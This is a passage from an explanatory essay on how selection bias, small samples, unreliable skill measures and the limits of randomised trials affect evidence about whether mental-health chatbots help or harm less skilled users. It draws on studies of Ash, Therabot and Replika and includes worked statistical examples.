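The third analysis did not confirm the role of education. *Is Self-Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy (iCBT) Harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) pooled data on 3,805 people from 13 trials of programmes without a human guide. Treatment again reduced deterioration, and none of the characteristics tested was significantly associated with deterioration. In the programmes that Ebert and colleagues studied, a guide could explain a difficult lesson or notice that someone was getting worse. If less educated people struggle mainly because the material is hard, removing the guide should widen the gap between education levels,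 but it did not in these data.

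## Who appears in testimonials, surveys and trials

Trial participants are people who tried a chatbot or agreed to try one, heard about the study, wanted to join, met its entry rules and stayed to the end. Testimonials come only from people who tried a chatbot and chose to write about their experience. User skill can affect who remains after each of these steps.

These filters matter because an average effect depends on the mix of people. Take the invented effects from the 80/20 example, +0.4 standard deviations for skilled users and −0.3 for the rest. A study in which 95% of participants are skilled would find an average effect of

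0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × (−0.3) = 0.38 − 0.015 = +0.365.

In a population where only 40% of people are skilled, the same chatbot has an average effect of

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.3) = 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02.

With these effects, the chatbot helps on average only if skilled users make up more than three-sevenths of the population, or about 43%.

### Trying a chatbot and staying with it

Many people who use AI for emotional support have already had professional help. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed 354 such people, and 61.0% had received mental health care at some point. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, the survey of people who used the support app Ash, 88% of those who answered the question had spoken to a mental health professional. The researchers emailed known users and entered those who completed the survey in a $500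 lottery. Of the 1,261 who completed it, 985 had spoken to a professional, 139 never had, and 137 did not answer.

This doesn't mean that 88% of all Ash users have had such help. Someone who is used to discussing their feelings with a professional may be more willing both to try a support app and to answer questions about it. People with low AI literacy, who tend to be more receptive to AI, may use ChatGPT instead and so never appear on a support app's mailing list.

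People who try an app after having therapy may not be typical of therapy patients either. Among 258 respondents who compared Ash with their past therapy, 67.1% rated Ash more helpful. Some described therapists who had ignored them or made them uncomfortable, and one wrote that the resulting lack of trust was "why I turned to AI". Someone whose therapist had helped them a great deal would have had less reason to look for an app, so the comparison probably favoured Ash.

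Many people soon stop using a chatbot. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an updated account of a study without a control group, reports on 299 Ash users followed for up to a year. In the first two weeks, 99% held at least one session. That share fell to 72% in weeks 5 and 6, 54% in weeks 7 to 10, and 35% in the whole second half of the year. The median user sent about 51 messages a week during the first six weeks and none in the second half of the year.

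Some people stop using a chatbot because they feel better, and others because it was useless or upset them. A survey of people who still use an app after a year will miss both groups. The Ash survey went to a list of known users, which could include people who had stopped, but those who still liked the app were probably more willing to spend ten minutes answering it.

### Getting into a trial

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers built for people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, excludes people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar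 disorder or active psychosis, but lists no rule about literacy, experience with AI or earlier therapy.

Less skilled users may still have been rare in the trial, because participants had to respond to an online advertisement for an AI therapist. About 60% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The researchers recognised that the trial may have attracted younger, technologically minded people who were open to AI.

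Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that almost 75% of the people given Therabot were not on medication or in other treatment at the time. We can infer little from that figure about their past experience of therapy, because it would include someone who had finished two years of therapy a month earlier.

Staff also reviewed the chatbot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. Users of an ordinary chatbot have to notice bad answers themselves, so less skilled users may have come to less harm in this trial than they would have without the staff.

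Other trials also exclude people with suicidal thoughts or severe illness. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health and found that five excluded people with suicidal thoughts. They report that the Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, an exclusion its registry entry does not mention. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot with 45 students, excluded anyone who reported any suicidal thoughts or scored above 14 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire.

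Such rules are a reasonable way to protect people from an untested treatment, but they also mean that a trial with no serious harm provides little evidence about people like Ms. A. Even when a trial admits people at high risk, a later review may leave them out. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, excludes people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders.

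Few studies systematically check for harm among the people they enroll. Only two of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed reported a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined "adverse event".

### Rules about literacy and therapy

Rules about suicidal thoughts and psychosis mainly keep out vulnerable people, but some studies also screen for skill. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a trial for Afghan women that turned away 185 applicants for having too little schooling and 184 for lacking English. Together, these two rules excluded about three times as many applicants as the 117 who met all the criteria. *User-Friendly Chatbot to Mitigate the Psychological Stress of Older Adults* included only literate people who actively used a mobile phone.

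*Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, a study of South Korean students, required participants to be willing to use chatbots and to have no difficulty conversing with them. Because it excluded people who have trouble using a chatbot, the study cannot show whether such difficulty affects the outcome.

Attitudes to AI can also determine who takes part in a trial. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) excluded people who strongly opposed using AI for mental health, along with anyone who had no current concerns. Of 1,300 people screened, 271 were eligible. Among the 180 participants who described their familiarity with AI, only six called themselves unfamiliar with it. The researchers measured AI literacy, but six people are too few to show how a chatbot affects people unfamiliar with AI.

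Studies sometimes have opposite rules about whether participants can be in therapy. One of the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded anyone in therapy or on psychiatric medication. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study* describes a planned trial of about 204 people who must already be in individual therapy. Each rule suits its study, since one tests a chatbot as the only treatment and the other as an addition to therapy. But neither study can show whether being in therapy changes a chatbot's effect.

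Some studies exclude people after randomisation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited people who used Google's health app and assigned them to AI agents that help patients prepare for an appointment. Its main analysis leaves out anyone who never had a substantive health conversation with their agent. If one agent is harder to start using, less skilled people may give up on it more often. Those who remain in its group would then be more skilled than those using the other agent, even though the original assignment was random.

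### Dropping out

The Therabot study lost only seven of its 210 participants in eight weeks. Most studies lose more. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being*, a review of studies with college students, mentions one with a dropout rate of 61%. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with 486 undergraduates, 65.8% completed all four surveys and 15.4% completed only the first or one other. Response rates in the final week were 74% in one group and 70% in the other.

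Different kinds of people can leave each group of a trial even when the dropout rates are similar. If 30% of people leave each group, for example, those who leave the chatbot group might mostly be people the chatbot upset, while those who leave the control group might mostly have recovered and lost interest. The remaining chatbot users would then look better off than their original group, and the remaining controls would look worse off than theirs.

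Dropout can also make harm look rarer than it is. In Hull and colleagues' study, five of 217 participants (2.3%) had clearly worse depression after six weeks, which the researchers say is far below the rates reported for people on waiting lists. But the sample had 299 people, so 82 had no result at six weeks, and the comparison depends heavily on how they fared. If we assume, for illustration, that a fifth of them got worse, the overall rate rises to 7%.

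Hull and colleagues checked whether missing data changed their results and found no significant difference, but such checks rely on assumptions about the missing scores. The study also included only people with at least one follow-up assessment, so anyone who tried Ash once and never came back could not be among the 299.

### What comments leave out

The main analysis of the Ash survey covers only the 395 respondents whose comments the researchers could code for barriers to therapy, such as shame, cost or lack of access. Of these, 73.9% had received therapy, and 70.8% said they believed Ash could help with their mental health "quite a bit" or "a great deal". Those answers could reflect hope as well as experience.

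Among people who rated Ash but did not write a codable comment, 63.4% rated it that highly, compared with 66.0% of everyone who gave a rating. The researchers describe the ratings of people who did and did not write codable comments as similar, but the gap between them is 7.4 percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size.

People without therapy experience were, unexpectedly, better represented among the comments than in the survey as a whole. Of the 139 people who had never seen a professional, 102 (73%) wrote a codable comment, compared with 30% of those who had. The wording of the questionnaire probably explains much of this difference. The researchers directly asked people without therapy experience why they had never seen a professional, but invited the others to share any other thoughts about professionals.

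The survey's most striking result concerns shame about therapy:

| | Mentioned shame or stigma | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Had had therapy | 4.46 (46 people) | 3.82 (228 people) |
| Had never had therapy | 3.96 (25 people) | 3.96 (73 people) |

The figures are average ratings of Ash on a scale from 1 to 5. Mentioning shame was associated with higher ratings only among people who had had therapy. The evidence for this difference between the two groups is modest (p = 0.036), since only 25 people without therapy experience mentioned shame.

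The proposed explanation is that some people find it hard to open up to a therapist and feel safer with software that will not judge them. This may be true, but the table shows a pattern in users' opinions, not an effect of Ash. Everyone surveyed used the app, so there was no comparison group. Someone who felt ashamed in front of a therapist might like Ash because it is not a person, even if it does nothing for their depression. Others who felt the same shame but found Ash useless may have ignored the email.

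The comparison is also harder because respondents were asked different questions. Someone who mentions shame when asked why they avoided therapy may feel it less strongly than someone who raises it when asked for any other thoughts.

Two of the survey's four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has funded a third author's research. That does not make the results wrong, and the authors published the comparison that reveals the gap between people who commented and people who did not. They also say that perceived helpfulness does not directly measure effectiveness. But a company has an interest in which questions researchers ask, and a survey of how existing users feel about its app is unlikely to show much of the harm.

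### Testimonials and news reports

Testimonials can mislead even if every one of them is true. Suppose a chatbot helps 60% of its users, leaves 25% unchanged and harms 15%, and those it helps are the most likely to post about it.

| | Users | Share who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 6,000 | 10% | 600 |
| Unchanged | 2,500 | 2% | 50 |
| Harmed | 1,500 | 1% | 15 |

Of the 665 posts, 90% are favourable and 2% report harm, although the chatbot harmed 15% of its users. Collecting more posts would not correct this difference if people kept posting at the same rates.

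The example also makes the generous assumption that people know how the chatbot affected them. Tom would have done better without it, but he might well write one of the favourable posts.

People may be slow to report harm because they are ashamed, are too ill, or have moved on. Those who do write often write for a particular audience. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* uses Reddit posts to study people who turned to AI when in distress, and describes such posts as partial accounts that the online community helps to shape. Members of a fan forum for a companion app, for example, may not welcome complaints about the app.

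Unlike testimonials, news reports and lawsuits overrepresent users who were harmed. A user who felt a bit better after talking to ChatGPT is not newsworthy and has no reason to sue. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom it harms 150,000 and helps 600,000. If journalists and lawyers take up one in 500 cases of harm and one in 20,000 cases of benefit, there will be 300 stories of harm and 30 of benefit, so 91% of the stories will be about harm. Someone who reads only the news and someone who reads only testimonials would reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

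News and court cases also over-represent severe harm with a clear record, such as a death after months of saved conversations. These cases can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it might happen, which a small trial could easily miss, but they can't show how common it is. Someone who quietly stops ringing his brother may not appear in the testimonials or the lawsuits.

### Reweighting a sample

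Researchers can correct for some of these filters by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in their sample. If 950 of a study's 1,000 participants are skilled, but only 40% of the target population is, each skilled participant gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42 and each less skilled participant gets 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. With the invented effects from the start of this section, the weighted average is −0.02, which is correct for that population.

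The correction makes the estimate much less precise, because 50 people now represent 60% of the population. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 136, so the study of 1,000 people is roughly as informative as an unweighted study of 136.

Reweighting works only if researchers measure the characteristics that matter and know how common they are in the target population. In the Ash survey, people who commented gave Ash an average rating of 3.95, compared with 3.85 among everyone who gave a rating. Weighting the commenters to match the whole survey's mix of people with and without therapy experience would lower their average only to about 3.93, because the two groups of commenters gave almost the same average rating (3.93 and 3.96). People who liked Ash more were more likely to comment,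 and their therapy experience does not account for that.

A similar problem could affect the 50 less skilled people in the invented study. If they joined because they were unusually confident with new technology, giving each a weight of 12 would not make them resemble the people who stayed away. And if the study had no less skilled participants, there would be nobody to give the extra weight to.

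### Encouragement and preference trials

Another approach is to leave people free to choose but randomly encourage some of them to use a chatbot. In a randomised encouragement trial, half the participants might receive a free subscription and a reminder. Suppose 50% of the encouraged group and 20% of the others use the chatbot, and the encouraged group's wellbeing ends up 0.06 standard deviations higher on average. If encouragement affects wellbeing only by getting more people to use the chatbot, and puts nobody off using it, the chatbot's average effect on those who used it because of the encouragement is

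0.06 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.2.

This design is closer to ordinary life than a trial that tells people to use a chatbot every day. But the 0.2 applies only to the 30% whose choice depended on the encouragement. It excludes enthusiasts who would have used the chatbot anyway, and people who ignored the reminder, who may include many less skilled users. Offering them personal help setting up the chatbot might get more of them to use it. However, the help might also teach them to use it well, or the visit itself might cheer them up, and the estimate would then include those benefits as effects of the chatbot.

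In a preference trial, researchers first ask people whether they would choose the chatbot, then randomly split them into two groups. People in one group get their choice, while researchers randomly assign treatments in the other. In the second group, researchers can compare the chatbot's effects on people who wanted it and people who did not. If it helped those who wanted it by 0.3 and harmed those who did not by 0.1, a clinic would have reason to offer the chatbot as an option but not to make it the default for everyone on a waiting list.

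This design would help researchers study self-selection, but people with strong preferences may refuse to join a trial that could assign them the other treatment. Studies that screen out opponents of AI, as *Talking to an AI Mirror* did, could not use the design to learn how a chatbot affects those opponents. Researchers would also need to measure skill separately, because it differs from preference.

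### Matching Replika users on Reddit

When a trial is not possible, researchers can compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who don't. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had used phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

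Yuan and colleagues compared Replika users with people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often the person posted, which words they used and how often their posts showed signs of distress. The researchers then compared only people with similar likelihoods, which left 1,984 Replika users.

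The researchers also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users, so that constant differences between the groups cancel out. The share of posts that a computer program classed as lonely rose by about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in each comparison group. The share classed as expressing suicidal thoughts rose by between 0.6 and 1.4 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers treat as a good sign.

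These results are a reason for concern, but they do not establish that Replika made people lonelier. Someone whose marriage has just ended may start using Replika and writing about loneliness in the same month. Matching users on their earlier posts can't remove this problem, because those posts came before the separation. The first forum post is also an imperfect starting date, because people may have used Replika for months before writing about it. After that date, their posts include those in Replika forums, where loneliness is probably a common subject, so some of the rise may reflect where they were writing rather than how they felt.

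Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to companion chatbots would be impractical and unethical. That seems too strong for chatbots in general, since the Mexican trial randomly gave women access to a support app. The argument is more persuasive for romantic companions, because being told to start a relationship is very different from choosing to start one.

The method also keeps some of the selection effects it was meant to avoid. Replika had about 30 million users by 2024, so the 1,984 in the analysis were roughly one in 15,000. All of them wrote publicly about the app in a forum devoted to it. The researchers did not match people directly on therapy, health literacy or AI literacy, or report separate results for more and less skilled users.

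### Recruiting the people who are missing

Researchers can learn about absent groups only by recruiting them, and some have begun to. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* followed its analysis of Reddit with a survey of people who had used AI for support and had recently experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient care, or a diagnosed condition. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of the chatbot Sona, changed its entry rules partway through to admit only people with at least mild symptoms, so that enough users would mention suicidal thoughts.

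Both studies recruited through online panels, where people sign up to take part in research. The first phase of the Sona study also required participants to know English, have a smartphone, and have either a job or health insurance. These methods reach vulnerable people whom many trials turn away, but probably few people who find reading or technology difficult.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* instead recruited people waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service in London. Participants did not have to notice an advertisement for an AI app, but they did need a referral for therapy. Recruiting the man who reads with difficulty, whose daughter checks every answer with him, would take still more effort. Researchers might have to find him through his doctor, read the questions aloud, and let his daughter take part as she does at home.

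## How to measure uneven effects and the share of people harmed

Once a trial includes less skilled people, researchers can estimate how the chatbot affects them and compare that with its effect on everyone else. This comparison needs far more participants than estimating an average effect does, and it still doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed.

### The effect in a subgroup

If *S* is a person's skill, the subgroup effect at skill level *s* is

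effect(*s*) = average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) among people with *S* = *s*.

Nobody's outcome can be observed both with and without the chatbot. But in a randomised trial, the less skilled people who got the chatbot are comparable with those who didn't, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the chatbot's average effect on less skilled people.

Researchers often estimate the effects on both groups together with a regression, a formula that they fit to everyone's data:

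*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × chatbot + *b*₂ × skill + *b*₃ × (chatbot × skill) + error.

"Chatbot" is 1 for people given the chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and "skill" is 1 for skilled people and 0 for less skilled people. This example uses the invented trial in which skilled people gain 0.4 standard deviations and less skilled people lose 0.3. It also assumes that without the chatbot, skilled people average 0.2 and less skilled people average 0.

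| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ | 0 | Average outcome of less skilled people without the chatbot |
| *b*₁ | −0.3 | Effect of the chatbot on less skilled people |
| *b*₂ | 0.2 | How much better skilled people do without the chatbot |
| *b*₃ | 0.7 | How much more skilled people gain from the chatbot |

The effect on skilled people is *b*₁ + *b*₃ = 0.4. Skill is a moderator if *b*₃ is not zero, whatever the value of *b*₂. Statisticians call *b*₃ an interaction and a test of whether it differs from zero an interaction test.

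*b*₁ is the chatbot's effect on people whose skill is coded 0, not its average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, recommends coding the two groups as −0.5 and +0.5. *b*₁ is then the midpoint of the two groups' effects, which is 0.05 here. The average effect is still +0.26, because 80% of the people in this trial are skilled.

### When only one group's result is significant

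Many researchers skip the interaction test and conclude that a treatment works for only one group because its benefit is statistically significant in that group but not in the other. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* illustrates the mistake with two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance from one study to the next.) Only the first estimate is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily produce it.

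Readers are especially likely to mistake a difference in statistical significance for a difference in effect when one group is small. Suppose a chatbot helps everybody by 0.3 standard deviations, and a trial has 320 skilled participants and 80 less skilled ones. The standard errors are about 0.11 and 0.22, so a typical result would be significant for the skilled group but not for the less skilled group. A careless reader would conclude that the chatbot doesn't help less skilled people, but the trial recruited too few of them to detect the benefit reliably.

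*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks researchers to report the difference between subgroup effects with its confidence interval, not only a p-value. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those used interaction tests. Use of these tests has not risen steadily. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* lists four reviews of medical and surgical trials, in which the share reporting an interaction test was 13% in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000–2003 and 27% in 2005–2006.

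### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is as large as they assume. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero.

Suppose a trial has *N* people in two equal arms, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average effect is 2/√*N*. To detect an average effect of 0.3, the trial needs

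0.3 = 2.8 × 2/√*N*, so *N* ≈ 350.

To compare the effects on two equal subgroups, researchers have to estimate four averages, each from a quarter of the people. The standard error of the difference between the effects is therefore 4/√*N*, twice as large. If the true difference is 0.15, half the size of the average effect, the trial needs

0.15 = 2.8 × 4/√*N*, so *N* ≈ 5,600.

That is 16 times as many people. The standard error is twice as large and the effect is half as large, so their ratio is four times as large, and the required sample grows with the square of that ratio. Unequal subgroups increase the required sample further. If a share *p* of the sample is less skilled, the standard error is 2/√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

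| What the trial should detect | Less skilled share of sample | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.3 | Any | 350 |
| Difference of 0.15 | 50% | 5,600 |
| Difference of 0.15 | 30% | 6,600 |
| Difference of 0.15 | 10% | 15,500 |
| Difference of 0.7 | 20% | 400 |

The last row is the invented trial in which skilled people gain 0.4 and the others lose 0.3. An ordinary trial could detect a difference that large if researchers measured skill. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives different sample sizes depending on whether the moderator reverses an effect, removes it or only weakens it. The hardest case to detect, and the least worrying, is a chatbot that helps everyone but helps less skilled people somewhat less.

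Most trials of mental health chatbots are much too small to measure how effects differ between subgroups. A trial with 210 people, like the Therabot trial, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.77 standard deviations or more between two subgroups' effects, even if the subgroups were equal in size. A trial with 350 people has about a 10% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.15. Statistically significant estimates from that trial would average about 0.5, more than three times the true difference, because only exaggerated estimates reach significance in a trial that small.

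A non-significant interaction test in a small trial is weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, as Pincus and colleagues point out. They want researchers to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to calculate statistical power from that figure rather than from the difference they observed.

Researchers need fewer people if they measure the outcome before the trial and adjust for it. If the two measurements correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variation, and the required sample falls from 5,600 people to about 3,600. Repeating the outcome survey also helps. The Mexican trial, with 1,964 women, estimated the difference between those with and without recent therapy to within about 0.11. The simple formula gives 0.18 at best for that sample size, and the trial probably did better because it combined three surveys.

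### Recruiting extra less skilled people

If only 10% of the population is less skilled, researchers can still recruit enough less skilled people to make up half of the sample, which reduces the required sample size from 15,500 to 5,600. Finding 2,800 less skilled people means screening about 28,000, but screening with a short test is still much cheaper than following thousands of extra people for months.

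The average effect in this sample no longer describes the population, but researchers can correct it by reweighting. This lowers the effective sample size for the average from 5,600 to about 3,400, which is still nearly ten times the number needed to detect an average effect of 0.3.

Recruitment targets also protect a trial's statistical power if researchers misjudge who will enroll. If they enrolled 6,600 people expecting 30% to be less skilled, but only 10% were, power would drop from 80% to about 45%.

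### Unreliable measures of skill

All these figures assume that researchers know who is skilled. A real test score combines a person's skill with noise, such as lucky guesses and misread questions. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) proves that in a randomised trial with purely random noise,

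estimated *b*₃ = true *b*₃ × reliability,

on average. If each extra unit of skill truly adds 0.15 to the chatbot's effect, a test with a reliability of 0.71 will give about 0.107.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, of 0.71 for AICOS-S, a 12-question test of AI literacy, and 0.83 for the 51-question original. Using the short version would raise the required sample by about 41% compared with a perfectly reliable test. The full test suits research on less skilled users better than its average reliability suggests, because *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.93 for people somewhat below average and 0.77 for the highest scorers.

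Splitting people into "skilled" and "less skilled" can lose more information. If two equal groups truly differ by 0.15 but the test misclassifies 20% of each, the measured difference is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.15 = 0.09. The trial would then need about 15,500 people to detect it, instead of 5,600.

Self-ratings are worse than noisy tests because they may hardly measure skill at all. Verí combined three studies that gave people both a self-rating and a test of AI literacy, and found an average correlation of 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). If a self-rating is related to the chatbot's effect only through tested skill, a true moderation of 0.15 per standard deviation of skill would appear as about 0.008 per standard deviation of self-rating, which no realistic trial could detect. The three studies come from a single research programme, so the correlation may be higher elsewhere. But most available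 scales rely on self-ratings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which test performance.

A large interaction measured with a poor scale doesn't imply that the true interaction is even larger, though researchers sometimes argue that it does. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) cites work by Loken and Gelman showing that measurement error can be associated with larger estimates, particularly in small samples. Noise makes estimates vary more, and those that happen to be large are the ones that reach statistical significance.

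The errors may also be systematic. An AI literacy test in English partly measures English proficiency, so immigrants might score low even if they are expert at questioning a chatbot. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* warns that such errors can invalidate a comparison of subgroups even when researchers assign the treatment at random and measure the outcome perfectly.

### Why a trial cannot count the people harmed

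A subgroup effect is an average, so a group can gain overall while some of its members lose. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website with a 50% click rate under both its old and new designs. The data would look the same whether the new design affected nobody or caused every user who would not have clicked to start clicking and every user who would have clicked to stop.

For an outcome such as recovery, which either happens or doesn't, there are four kinds of people. Suppose that 60% recover with the chatbot and 50% without it. Here are two of the many populations that fit those figures:

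| | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 10% |
| Recover only with the chatbot (helped) | 10% | 50% |
| Recover only without the chatbot (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Don't recover either way | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 60% and the first and third add up to 50%. A trial measures only those two sums. It does not show how the same person would do both with and without the treatment, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains.

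The two sums still limit the share harmed. Call the recovery rate with the chatbot *p*₁ and the rate without it *p*₀. Everyone who is harmed would have recovered without the chatbot, so the share harmed can't exceed *p*₀. They also fail to recover with it, so the share can't exceed 1 − *p*₁. And since the share helped minus the share harmed equals *p*₁ − *p*₀, the share harmed must be at least *p*₀ − *p*₁ whenever that is positive. Together,

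max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁).

With rates of 60% and 50%, the share harmed lies between 0 and min(50%, 40%) = 40%, and the two rates alone allow no tighter limits. More participants would make the rates more precise but would not close the gap between the limits. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, make the same point about predictions for individuals, which generally stay uncertain however large the trial is.

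Measuring a characteristic that predicts recovery does narrow the range. Suppose the sample consists of equal halves, skilled and less skilled, with these recovery rates:

| | With the chatbot | Without it | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled half | 85% | 55% | 0% to 15% |
| Less skilled half | 35% | 45% | 10% to 45% |
| Everyone | 60% | 50% | 5% to 30% |

The overall recovery rates haven't changed, but the range for the share of people harmed is now the average of the ranges for the two halves. Its lower end has risen above zero because less skilled people recover less often with the chatbot than without it, which can only happen if the chatbot harms at least 10% of them. Apart from sampling error, this conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about which people are harmed or how.

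Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Switching from private to public job counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding work within six months. The average rates alone were consistent with the switch harming nobody. Once Kallus used the participants' recorded characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero, even allowing for sampling error, so the switch must harm some people. But the method can't identify them individually.

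A yes-or-no outcome also misses some harm. Tom reaches 40 with the chatbot and would have reached 46 without it. If recovery means reaching 50, he doesn't recover either way and so doesn't count as harmed.

### Whether counting people is the right goal

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that counting the people harmed ignores how badly each is harmed and can produce circular rankings. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. At least half would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong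 antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if they had not been treated.

Sawant and Stensrud would instead score how good each outcome is and compare the averages, which can't produce a circular ranking in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The risk of a circular ranking is a good reason not to choose between three chatbots by counting the people each one harms, but a weaker reason not to report the count. A clinic considering a chatbot with a good average would still want to know how many patients it might harm.

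### Searching for moderators with a causal forest

An interaction test requires researchers to choose a moderator. If they have recorded dozens of characteristics and don't know which matter, they can use a causal forest. Researchers used this method in the Mexican trial and found no harmed group. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024) explains how it works.

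The program first predicts each person's outcome from their characteristics, ignoring whether they got the treatment, and subtracts that prediction from the actual outcome. This removes much of the variation that comes from characteristics such as living alone, which makes differences in the treatment's effect easier to see.

Next it builds a tree. It tries every possible cut-off on every characteristic, for example an AI literacy score above or below 6, and estimates the treatment's effect on each side. It keeps the cut-off with the largest difference in effect, then repeats the search within each side. This produces small groups, such as people under 30 with low AI literacy and no experience of therapy.

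A tree built this way will find differences even if none exist, because the program chooses the cuts that show the biggest contrast, even when that contrast is due to chance. One protection is a rule called honesty, which *Precision Mental Health* (2025) describes in work on depression treatments. Within each tree, the program uses a person's outcome either to choose the cuts or to estimate the effects in the resulting groups, never both. The program then builds many trees from different random parts of the data and combines them. A person's estimated effect depends mostly on the people who often end up in the same group.

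Individual estimates are still noisy, so a wide spread of them doesn't show that effects really vary. To check whether they do, Sverdrup and colleagues test the forest on people who weren't used to build it. Their example uses 2,542 US soldiers to study whose risk of post-traumatic stress disorder rises most after heavy combat stress. They built the forest with 60% of the soldiers, then used it to sort the other 40% into quarters by predicted effect. Heavy combat stress had almost no effect in the quarter with the lowest predictions and a large effect in the quarter with the highest. A test on the held-out soldiers confirmed that the effects varied (p = 0.02). Combat stress was not assigned at random, so these effects also depend on adjustment for the soldiers' 410 recorded characteristics.

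Even with a held-out sample, a result can depend on a lucky split, and researchers can keep dividing the data until they get a split they like. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, therefore repeat the whole procedure with many random splits. They report the median estimate and median p-value, and apply a stricter standard to account for the splitting.

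These checks matter because apparent patterns often disappear in new data. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tested 17 methods, including causal forests, on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. In the data used to build the models, patients predicted to be harmed by aspirin did do worse on it. In the held-out data, that pattern disappeared, and none of the methods predicted reliably. Aspirin's effect may simply not vary much with the characteristics that doctors recorded. But if 20,000 patients aren't enough, a causal forest built from a chatbot trial with 300 participants deserves little trust. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) describes the opposite failure, in which an algorithm misses real differences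 because the sample is small and there are many characteristics.

Ordinary interaction tests also produce false discoveries when researchers run many of them. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trial in which 15 such tests had more than a 50% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Researchers can correct for this by lowering the significance threshold, as with the 40 possible coefficients in the four-week ChatGPT study.

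Neither method can test a characteristic that nobody recorded.

### Whether a hidden moderator can rescue any claim

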